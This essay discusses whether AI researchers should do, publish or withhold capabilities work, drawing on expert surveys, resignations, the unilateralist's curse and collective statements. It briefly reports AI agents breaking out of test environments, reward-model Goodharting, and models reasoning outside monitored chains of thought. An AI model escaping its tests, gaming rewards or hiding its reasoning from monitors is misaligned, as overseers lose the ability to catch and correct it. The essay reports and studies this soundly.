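Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about how hard alignment is. In the comments, the essay's author expects alignment not to be very hard and thinks much of the danger comes from developers who skip precautions. If so, it is very important that developers are careful. Soares thinks nobody yet understands modern AI well enough to build AGI safely, in which case careful developers would fail too.

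### Eleven experts

The eleven people who answered 80,000 Hours disagree widely. Roughly four advise against roles that advance capabilities as a default, three think such roles are often worthwhile, and four say it depends on the project or on precautions. These numbers don't represent the field as a whole, because the organisation chose people with a range of views and half of them did not reply. The answers also date from 2023 or earlier.

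Expert 5 takes the strictest view, that it is unacceptable to publish advances, release models openly or make the field look exciting, because nobody has a plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world. They want people to work for companies that stay behind the frontier and keep their research closed. Expert 3 would allow capabilities research by a team that works in strict secrecy and can tell when a system is unsafe, but warns that most teams that promise to become secretive later will by then have published enough for others to follow.

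Expert 10 thinks people concerned about AI risk worry too much about speeding up capabilities. They say one engineer usually has a small effect, which doesn't seem hard to outweigh by helping a company do better safety research. Expert 8 estimates that one more researcher adds only 1/6,000 to the field, based on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

Expert 9 disagrees, because a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the field's progress. A talented person who chooses safety over capabilities therefore both speeds up alignment and leaves more time for it. Contributions to research have been uneven, which supports Expert 9 on this point. A student who can't tell whether she will be one of the few can use the average of 1/6,000, but someone with a record of unusual discoveries should not.

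Expert 11 cares most about whether the leading AI companies can trust one another. They think a capabilities job is probably justified if the employee, without deceiving anyone, lowers by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it after building transformative AI first. A 0.1% reduction might be too little. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this. Expert 11 advises people who can't judge their effect on trust between companies to avoid capabilities research, advice that would rule out most researchers.

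### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A researcher who leaves may also influence people by leaving. The best-known recent example is Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but raced anyway because they expected any rival to be less responsible. He urged other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to just get on with their work.

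Coxon warned about where the race would lead. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had worked there for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made him more believable, because sceptics often dismiss such warnings from AI companies as marketing.

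His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic had about a million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Both men had led safety teams, so seniority does not explain the difference. Style may explain part of it, since Landymore describes Sharma's letter as cryptic and full of poetry in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. A researcher who plans to resign in protest can't count on wide attention.

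It is harder to say what this attention achieved. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to say what people should do about the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes that Sanders had already proposed legislation against superintelligence recently. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned against racing ahead two days before Coxon resigned. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, credit the surge in public attention both to Coxon and to company chiefs who called for a slowdown. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said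 he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

Two Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon but stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon and Hubinger disagree about whether that fear is a good enough reason to keep working.

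The warning was probably much more persuasive because Coxon had given up his job over it and people who still worked there confirmed it. He was also worth listening to because he had spent three years on the work he was now condemning, just as people noticed Joseph Redmon's departure because he had built YOLO. A student who never joins a company sends no such signal, and if the fog researcher quit, hardly anyone outside her department would hear of it.

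### Who replaces the leaver?

In the summer of 2026, commenters argued about this on the LessWrong page of Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher with a personal pledge against some kinds of capabilities work. One commenter thought that when a worried employee quits, the company hires someone slightly less competent and much less aware of the risk. The commenter guessed that if many such people had quit years earlier, AI agents would have started breaking out of their test environments about a year later than they did, but at companies that disclosed less and were more inclined to cover up the problem. The same commenter estimated that shaming researchers into leaving would slow the field by 1% and reduce its awareness of risk by 10%.

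Nobody has measured either number, but a hypothetical company shows what both depend on. It has 100 researchers, 50 of whom worry about AI risk, and five of the worried ones leave. Suppose each replacement gets 80% as much done as the person who left, and one replacement in five is worried.

| | The company fills all five posts | The company fills none |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 95 |
| Worried researchers | 46 | 45 |
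| Loss of output | 1% | 5% |
| Fall in the share who are worried | 8% | 5% |

The commenter's estimate is close to the middle column. If the company can't find replacements, leaving slows it five times as much and changes its culture less. AI companies pay very high salaries, which suggests good researchers are scarce, but AI agents can increasingly do the well-defined parts of a departed researcher's job. The middle column is probably more realistic for an ordinary engineer, and the right-hand one for someone with rare judgment about what to try next.

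The commenter's conclusion follows from the commenter's numbers. If dangerous AI is five years away, a 1% slowdown delays it by 18 days. If each year of delay reduces the risk by 2 percentage points, those 18 days reduce it by 0.1 points. Leaving would then lower the overall risk only if a 10% fall in awareness raised it by less than 0.1 points. If the total risk is 20%, that is less than one two-hundredth of it, and anyone who thinks cautious staff matter at all will expect a bigger effect. With a 5% slowdown, the delay would reduce the risk by 0.5 points, and the answer is less obvious.

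Another participant objected that this is the wrong comparison, because a person who quits can put the same effort into opposing the company from outside, for example by speaking or organizing. The participant cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose his equity. The public outcry over such agreements led OpenAI to abandon them, and Kokotajlo has since become one of the most widely read forecasters of AI progress. He would probably have achieved less by staying.

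But Kokotajlo was picked as an example because he succeeded. Most people who resign get little attention and have no career as a critic to move into. A researcher can more usefully compare her current job with what she would realistically do after leaving it. If she would take a similar job at another AI company, she would lose her influence at the first one and slow the field very little.

### Can insiders change a company?

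The argument for staying at an AI company depends on having influence there, and useful employees tend to have more of it. Expert 10 advises people at AI companies to spend at least 95% of their working time doing their jobs well and the rest questioning what the company does, because criticism from a high performer is far more powerful. But a high performer on a capabilities team is also the hardest to replace. An employee who says her research hardly matters because anyone could do it should also expect managers to pay little attention to her objections.

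Some jobs avoid this problem. A person who tests models for dangerous abilities may be hard to replace, and the work may not speed up capabilities much. Some people also see an advantage in having worried researchers work on capabilities. In a discussion of safety jobs, a commenter argued that managers can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" who talks about extinction, but would find it harder to dismiss an engineer who builds the models. Such an engineer may also see dangerous work that the safety team never hears about.

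Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, thinks that even safety researchers do harm by working for them. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that their presence helps a company recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and reassure customers. The company can also order them to work on its products. A commenter replied that the company would do all this anyway, slightly less effectively, with people who cared less about safety. 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Ellen and kept listing jobs at these companies, including some that were not in safety. The commenter's reply is fair about any one employee, but Ellen was also thinking about organisations that recommend such jobs. If they stopped, he argued, a whole community would realise that it might have to restrict the work.

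A company may also change its employees' views more than they change the company. Expert 1 has noticed that people at such companies tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and attributes much of this to motivated reasoning and the wish to fit in. Expert 4 can imagine someone who joins to learn, makes friends there and ends up thinking the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Expert 4 advises such people to keep friends who worry about AI.

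Marks's account of AI developers suggests the opposite: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Worried people may be more likely to rise or stay longer, so this doesn't prove that the work makes anyone more worried. Still, it is some evidence that people can spend years at an AI company without losing their fear of the technology. Unfortunately, they can also keep building it despite that fear. If Coxon is right that Anthropic's staff already understand the danger, one more worried employee will not raise awareness much there. She might raise it more at a company where few people share her view, but she would also have fewer allies and face more pressure to conform.

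Insiders can also raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* expresses both sympathy for this argument and doubts about it, and Ellen said he knew of no researcher who had yet blown the whistle on an AI company. The commenter he was debating replied that nothing had been dangerous enough yet. Hubinger and Marks have since shown that employees can speak bluntly in public. This is encouraging, but they were giving opinions, which is much less risky than revealing what an employer wants to hide.

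### Does safety research need the frontier?

If alignment researchers need the most capable models, many of them will have to work for the companies that build those models. The commenter who gave the 1% estimate thinks researchers do need these models, because alignment will depend on how developers build and train their systems. On this view, a researcher careful enough never to advance capabilities will also contribute nothing to safety. RLHF fits this view, since it made models both safer and more useful.

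A reader of *I Would Have Solved Alignment* thought that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need big models, and that caution is the better bet even if this is wrong. If everyone is cautious without needing to be, alignment slows down but capabilities slow down more. If nobody is cautious and the theorists were right, capabilities advance quickly and the alignment work gained is of little use. This may be a good argument for a whole field, but it doesn't apply to one person. When an alignment researcher gives up experiments on large models, alignment loses everything she would have learned from them, while capabilities research loses only the spillover.

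Expert 3 accepts that some alignment work will become much easier once AGI exists, but thinks some of it will still take years. They imagine a problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it, in a world where humanity can survive for only five years after AGI arrives. Researchers can do half the work in those five years, so they need 10 years before AGI to do the other half. If AGI arrives after nine years, they will have solved 95% of the problem when the five years end.

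The answer changes if access to AGI helps more. Suppose solving alignment takes 100 years without AGI and only four with it. Then researchers can solve it in the last five years even if they start from nothing, and bringing AGI forward by a year does not hurt their chances. People who expect alignment to work like this have a good reason to be at a frontier AI company when AGI arrives, and much less reason to fear a small speed-up today. Hubinger admits that Anthropic is not clearly on track to solve the problem, so access to frontier models has not been enough so far, but he might say the same of every group outside the companies.

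The main arguments for staying close to the frontier don't apply to the fog researcher, because she doesn't need a frontier model to find pedestrians and has no AI company to influence. If she drops the training procedure, she gives up a better detector and perhaps some standing in her field, and in return she delays the procedure until someone else finds it.

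## What can a researcher hold back without stopping?

The fog researcher can keep working on the training procedure without publishing everything. Her project will produce a trained detector, the code that trained it, a collection of labelled fog photographs and a written account of the procedure, and she can release or withhold each separately. What she should withhold depends on whom she is worried about.

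Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. A trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, mostly help people who can't afford to train one. Code mostly helps weaker engineers, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. A new idea can help even very strong teams if they would not have thought of it.

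| What she keeps back | Whom this hinders most | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Users who can't train a detector, such as a small militia | Small carmakers can't use the detector either |
| Code | Engineers who would struggle to rebuild it | Other researchers find it harder to check her results |
| Photographs | Anyone who wants to train or test a detector for fog | Real test pictures stay scarce |
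| Procedure | Skilled teams, including frontier AI companies | Nobody can build on her main idea, and she gets little credit |
| Everything, for a year | Everyone, for a year | Cars hit people the detector would have spotted |

These parts overlap, because anyone who reads the training code can see the procedure. She could also give the finished detector to carmakers under a contract that forbids other uses. Pedestrians would get much of the benefit, while drone makers and AI companies would get little. But independent researchers could not test the detector properly, and someone might copy it from a car.

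A researcher who published only her detection scores would still tell other groups that a large improvement is possible. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, which Rob Bensinger wrote from Nate Soares's notes, Soares wants researchers to withhold even the news that something can be done. He also expects unpublished work to leak over time, and he thinks secret capabilities research still brings AGI closer, though potentially by a lot less than published research would.

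### When does publishing help defenders?

Researchers who publish a risky result often argue that defenders will learn from it too. This is often true of software flaws. The finder usually warns the maker before publishing. The maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically, and the fix removes the flaw completely. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the argument carries over to AI. They ask whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge without publication, and whether each could use it. They also ask how many more people would work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. By these measures, the case for publication is much weaker in other fields than in software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete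 remedy was for each building to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

The weaknesses that AI exploits may often be harder to fix than software bugs, and more like flaws in locks, because a system that imitates people can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fakes helps less than one might hope, because an attacker with access to the detector can discard the fakes it catches and use the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, though they reason from examples and don't estimate the fraction.

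The fog researcher's detector does badly on these questions. People a drone might hunt in fog would gain little from reading how it finds them, except perhaps some ideas for camouflage. Pedestrians would benefit, but Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, so she has to add those herself. They also leave out general progress in AI and discuss only deliberate misuse in depth.

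They give one piece of advice that conflicts with the formula for weighing harm against safety. They say a researcher should ignore the fact that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good question for someone writing a journal's rules, but it is less useful for predicting what one researcher's silence will achieve, because the other group may publish regardless of what she wants the field to do.

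### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually plausible text. OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It planned to release them in stages, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

While OpenAI was holding back the largest GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt it and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat and help people guard against it. The team published the code, gave the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone some months later. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce,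 had criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that the danger was a reason for more openness. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 that November.

The students' success is limited evidence against withholding. They had OpenAI's description of the method, so they showed that withholding the weights does not stop skilled people who can read the paper, but not that withholding the method would have been futile. Staged release also somewhat delayed access for people who could not have trained such a model themselves, although the students' release shortened that delay.

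Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the whole family of methods that a paper will lead to, because later methods may overcome the first one's limitations. Critics had argued against caution on the grounds that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but Grover and Socher's model could soon write text to fit a given title. If the fog researcher's first detector is too slow to run on a drone, she should not assume the next one will be too.

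### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups discover the fog researcher's training procedure, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one group publishes, which is enough to make the procedure public.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model an action has a true value V. Each of N people estimates V with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, and V is negative, the chance that somebody wrongly acts is

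P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If the action's true value V is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The risk rises even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

The same thing happens in reverse when any one person can block an action. If each of the fog researcher's co-authors can veto publication, the most pessimistic of them decides, and the group will withhold too much.

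Comparing notes could help the groups avoid the curse, but they may disagree about whether to tell each other about a dangerous result at all, and people often still disagree after a long discussion. A researcher can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. The bidder offers less than her own estimate because she will win only if everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a researcher should ask what publishing is probably worth if everyone else with the same result has decided against it.

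In one version of the model, true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation 1. Four people then do best if each acts only when her estimate is above 1. When V is −1, this cuts the chance of a wrong publication from 50% to 9%. When V is +1 and publishing would do good, the chance that anybody publishes falls only from almost 100% to 94%, because several people have the result and at least one of them will probably still publish it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post on the model, makes a similar point.

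Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that researchers act as the group decides, even if they still disagree. Letting one member decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, would bring the risk in the example with ten groups back down to 10%. A majority vote would lower it much further, because at least six of the ten would have to be wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. People who can't hold a vote can imagine one, and act only if they think the majority would agree.

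All these figures assume that the groups err independently. But researchers in one field read the same papers and hear the same reassuring arguments, so they tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all ten groups are wrong, and otherwise none are, so the curse disappears and voting offers no advantage.

Some mavericks have also done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and he would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better. They add that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse helped correct that bias. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

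Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks institutions often prevent the problem. A chemist whose software finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch them. The curse matters more with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, where no later check would catch the mistake. Armstrong put future AI in all three groups, but not the AI of 2016. A carmaker would test the fog researcher's detector before selling it, but nobody would test her training procedure before using it to build a more powerful model.

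Withholding can also end suddenly when a researcher changes his mind about what others are doing. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which made an enormously powerful bomb conceivable. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about the idea, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing he had overestimated the German threat.

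### Waiting for someone else to publish

Steven Byrnes judges case by case what to publish, but he holds back any idea that would be important if true and that other people would have to discover anyway on the way to AGI. He considers this a clear win because, if the idea is true, somebody else will publish it sooner or later, and then he can discuss it openly and build on it. Until then, he may keep thinking about it in private.

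A common excuse for publishing is that someone else will publish the idea soon, so going first does little harm. This supports the rule equally well, because if another group will publish soon, waiting also does little harm. If that group is six months away, safety researchers lose six months of open discussion, but capabilities researchers don't get the idea six months early.

This works best for safety ideas that nobody needs until AI is much more powerful. It works less well for the fog researcher, because pedestrians need her detector now. She could give carmakers the detector and hold back the procedure, but she may hold it back too long. Frontier companies keep many of their discoveries secret, so they could be using her procedure for years before anyone publishes it. A calendar date, or the day AI agents find the procedure without her help, would be a useful second trigger.

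### Secrecy by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further than Byrnes. In November 2018 it announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

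MIRI explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that it could not tell in advance what its insights would lead to. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors but doesn't speed up a computer, and MIRI would want to share those widely. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

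MIRI also gave a more psychological reason. Its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas that might advance capabilities, and that they thought more freely in private because they could decide later whether to share. MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, attract donors, get criticism and work with outsiders, but still thought its research would go faster overall. The evidence for this was its own staff's reports about their thinking, and people who have just chosen a policy may not be the best judges of it.

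The problem with donors did arise in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, when a reader asked for at least the costs and working hours of the secret projects. A staff member replied that people overestimated the role of secrecy and that MIRI had other reasons for not publishing full lists of its work. MIRI's big research push of 2020 and 2021 did not succeed, but nobody can say whether it would have succeeded with more openness.

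A later team at MIRI came to regret its secrecy, which was not quite the same as the 2018 policy. The team had worried that a way of thinking it learned from Soares would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities research there. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa, a member of the team, concluded that they had lacked the evidence for this worry and "should have shared more".

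Kwa gave very rough odds. He put the chance that this way of thinking was useful at 15%. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading with careful sharing and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people. Multiplying these gives a total risk of roughly 2% to 7.5%. Earlier he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would triple the total risk. Soares answered that he had never been confident any of his ideas would work, only that some might. He added that his agreement with the team's leader let the leader decide what to share, and that the rest of the team may not have understood this.

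Kwa's odds don't settle whether the team was too cautious. In the severe case worked out earlier, even a 1% chance of a large breakthrough was enough to outweigh most safety projects, and Kwa's estimate is 2%. On his figures, sharing was right only if the resulting speed-up would have been small or other safety researchers would have gained a lot. His verdict is more convincing as a criticism of the team's evidence, since the team restricted itself based on one senior person's model of what might happen.

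### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers faced the same question after other people used induction heads to design H3. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, worries about H3 on Twitter led to the discussion behind Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend choosing the audience to suit the risk. A researcher can send a private document to a few trusted people, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put a paper on a public preprint server, or submit it to a conference. A paper that finds one more example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. A new insight into how networks work in general is riskier because it could lead to better designs, so only trusted people should see it at first. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that safely publishing five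 minor results teaches a researcher little about what a major one would do. They tell beginners not to worry much about a first project.

Sharing results with only a small circle also has drawbacks. It excludes newcomers, hurts academics who need publications to get jobs, and limits the criticism a result gets. If solving alignment takes many people who build on one another's work, secrecy makes a solution less likely.

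Commenters on the forum post disagreed sharply about whether to publish interpretability research. One thought publishing was obviously right, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities that even a shared result mostly helps the smaller group. Another expected that any understanding good enough to align a network would also be good enough to improve it. Someone who could read AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, well enough to rewrite it by hand would probably also know how to build something better.

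A commenter also quoted an argument that interpretability consists largely of tools, and that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix things. Its author would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. If a year's delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, losing six months raises it by one point, so the tools would have to lower it by more than that. They might do so if developers used them to find dangerous behaviour and then acted on what they found, but not if developers used them mainly to make models faster.

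*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that sharing information about what existing models can do significantly reduces risk, even though it may attract investment. This conflicts with Soares's wish to keep quiet about what is possible, but less than it seems, because test results for a model already in use warn people about something they are exposed to, while a report of a new, secret method mostly shows rivals what to work on.

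### Choosing a different question

Two of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked thought that publication was the wrong stage at which to be careful. Stephen Casper wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. Neel Nanda agreed that the choice of research matters more, and thought newcomers worry far too much about publishing. This makes sense, because a result that doesn't exist can't leak. But it requires researchers to foresee their results, and rules about publication are needed largely because researchers can't do that reliably.

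Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, has made a personal pledge that rules out certain topics in advance. He says it would forbid him to work directly on improving RLHF, on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, or on the written specifications of how a model should behave. He says he has never done any of this work at OpenAI, despite many opportunities.

Gao has studied how RLHF goes wrong when training continues until the reward model's scores no longer match what people like. Researchers call this Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it. Gao says he deliberately focused on how to study the problem rather than on improving RLHF in general.

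His distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a company that knows when the scores stop being reliable also knows when to stop training, which makes RLHF work better. Still, he can apply the pledge by looking at what a project is for, without estimating the odds of a breakthrough. The pledge also requires him to turn down some work that would have made models safer. Anyone who thinks that alignment and capabilities can't be separated will think he is giving up too much.

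The fog researcher could similarly pledge to study how detectors fail in fog and not to develop general training methods. She would photograph foggy streets, run the detectors that carmakers already use, and publish the pictures with the number of people each detector missed. Drone makers would gain little from pictures taken at the height of a car's bonnet. Other groups would train better detectors on her photographs, so her work would still advance capabilities somewhat, but mostly the ability to detect pedestrians. She would also have to set aside her training procedure, which may be the best idea of her career.

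## Does restraint work better when researchers act together?

In the formula for weighing harm against safety, c, the share of a speed-up due to the researcher, is a fixed number. But if other researchers will hold back only when she does, her decision can delay their work as well as her own, and her influence depends on how many of them join her.

### A threshold game

Suppose five university groups, including the fog researcher's, are close to finding a training procedure like hers. If at least four of them hold back, they delay the discovery by years. If fewer do, the remaining groups find it almost as soon as they would have if no one had held back. Each group values the delay at 3 units, and a group that holds back loses papers and grants worth 1 unit.

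The table gives the fog researcher's result for each choice. "Signing" means promising to hold back only if at least four of the five groups make the same promise.

| Other groups that join | She holds back regardless | She signs | She carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If she holds back anyway and too few groups join her, she loses a unit for nothing. All five groups might want the delay and still carry on because each expects the others to.

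Her best choice without a promise depends on what she expects. If each of the other four groups holds back with probability p, the chance that exactly three do is 4p³(1 − p), and only then does her choice decide the outcome. Holding back is worth its cost if

3 × 4p³(1 − p) > 1

This is true when p is between about 59% and 87%. If p is lower, her sacrifice will probably achieve nothing, and if it is higher, the others will probably succeed without her.

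The conditional promise removes the risk of acting alone because it binds nobody until four groups have signed. If p is 50%, then compared with carrying on, holding back whatever the others do leaves her 0.25 units worse off on average, while signing leaves her about 0.44 units better off.

She can still do slightly better by continuing her work while the other four sign. The groups could prevent this by having the agreement take effect only if all five sign, since then nobody could benefit from the delay without signing. But any one group could then block the agreement. If each group independently has a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is 59%, compared with 92% for at least four.

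A promise is also of little use if a group can break it without the others noticing. The groups could check one another's publications, but they would struggle to check unpublished experiments.

People disagree about whether frontier AI companies are playing a game of this kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* instead describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's project to apply RLHF to language models, rejects that description. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that nobody can rationally do capabilities research at a frontier company now. Irving thinks the situation is dangerous enough to justify stopping alone, and that each person or company that stops makes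 it easier for the next. Mowshowitz didn't agree yet, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

If Irving is right, someone who leaves early should consider herself partly responsible for some of the later departures. So far there is little sign that one departure leads to others. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two senior colleagues publicly supported him but stayed in their jobs.

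### Pacing the Frontier

The largest attempt by AI company employees to act together is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement they published on 28 July 2026. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" to control the speed of automated AI development. They argue that society may need more time, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

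The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also make no promise about their own work and do not specify the tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August. On the evening the statement came out, Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate what share of each company's staff had signed. Mowshowitz reproduced the estimates in his post on the statement.

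| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. The Google signatures include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Another published figure for OpenAI's staff is 4,500, which would raise its share to about 8%. The signers include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, so nobody knows what share of the people who advance capabilities signed.

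Many signatories work on speeding up AI progress but want someone to be able to slow it. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic. In his comment on the statement, he wrote that AI models now do more of his team's work every month and have significantly increased its rate of progress. He thought a rapid acceleration might be dangerous, so it would be prudent to have a way of slowing down. His colleague Jeremy Hadfield wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. This position is consistent, just as a driver can consider her speed safe and still want brakes.

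Some signatories think the race is already deadly. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "We can't do this unless everyone does." This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't explain why they haven't promised to stop if enough others do. Such a promise would require little of them until enough people had signed it. Gao has at least ruled out some kinds of capabilities work for himself. Coxon, who also signed the statement, resigned six weeks later.

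The statement may still make a later agreement easier. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the companies all see that the others want to slow down. In the game, this would raise everyone's estimate of p. But signing shows only that a person wants the option of slowing down. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, including many at Anthropic and OpenAI, even though both companies endorsed the statement. The anonymous signatories may have wanted to avoid online abuse, but people who won't put their names to a request their employer supports are unlikely to defy that employer.

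Some critics suspect that the signatories want rules that protect their employers from competition, or that they are advertising their products' power. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. That is probably true, but the suspicion is more reasonable about companies than about their staff, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company helped to shape the wording. O'Callahan also responds to the objection that China makes cooperation impossible. He says the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders would notice if they stopped doing so, though outsiders would not necessarily know what those companies were training in the meantime.

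Nate Soares thought the statement was progress but too soft, and would have written that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Every collective effort faces this tradeoff, because asking for less makes it easier to recruit enough people but achieves less once they join.

### Pachocki's essay

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement and went further on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards that developers must meet before going on, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary,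 but he believes broader measures are required.

Part of Pachocki's worry concerns OpenAI's heavy reliance on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. OpenAI tries not to train the models on whether that reasoning looks good, so that they have no incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Researchers could use extra time to repair the method or find a substitute.

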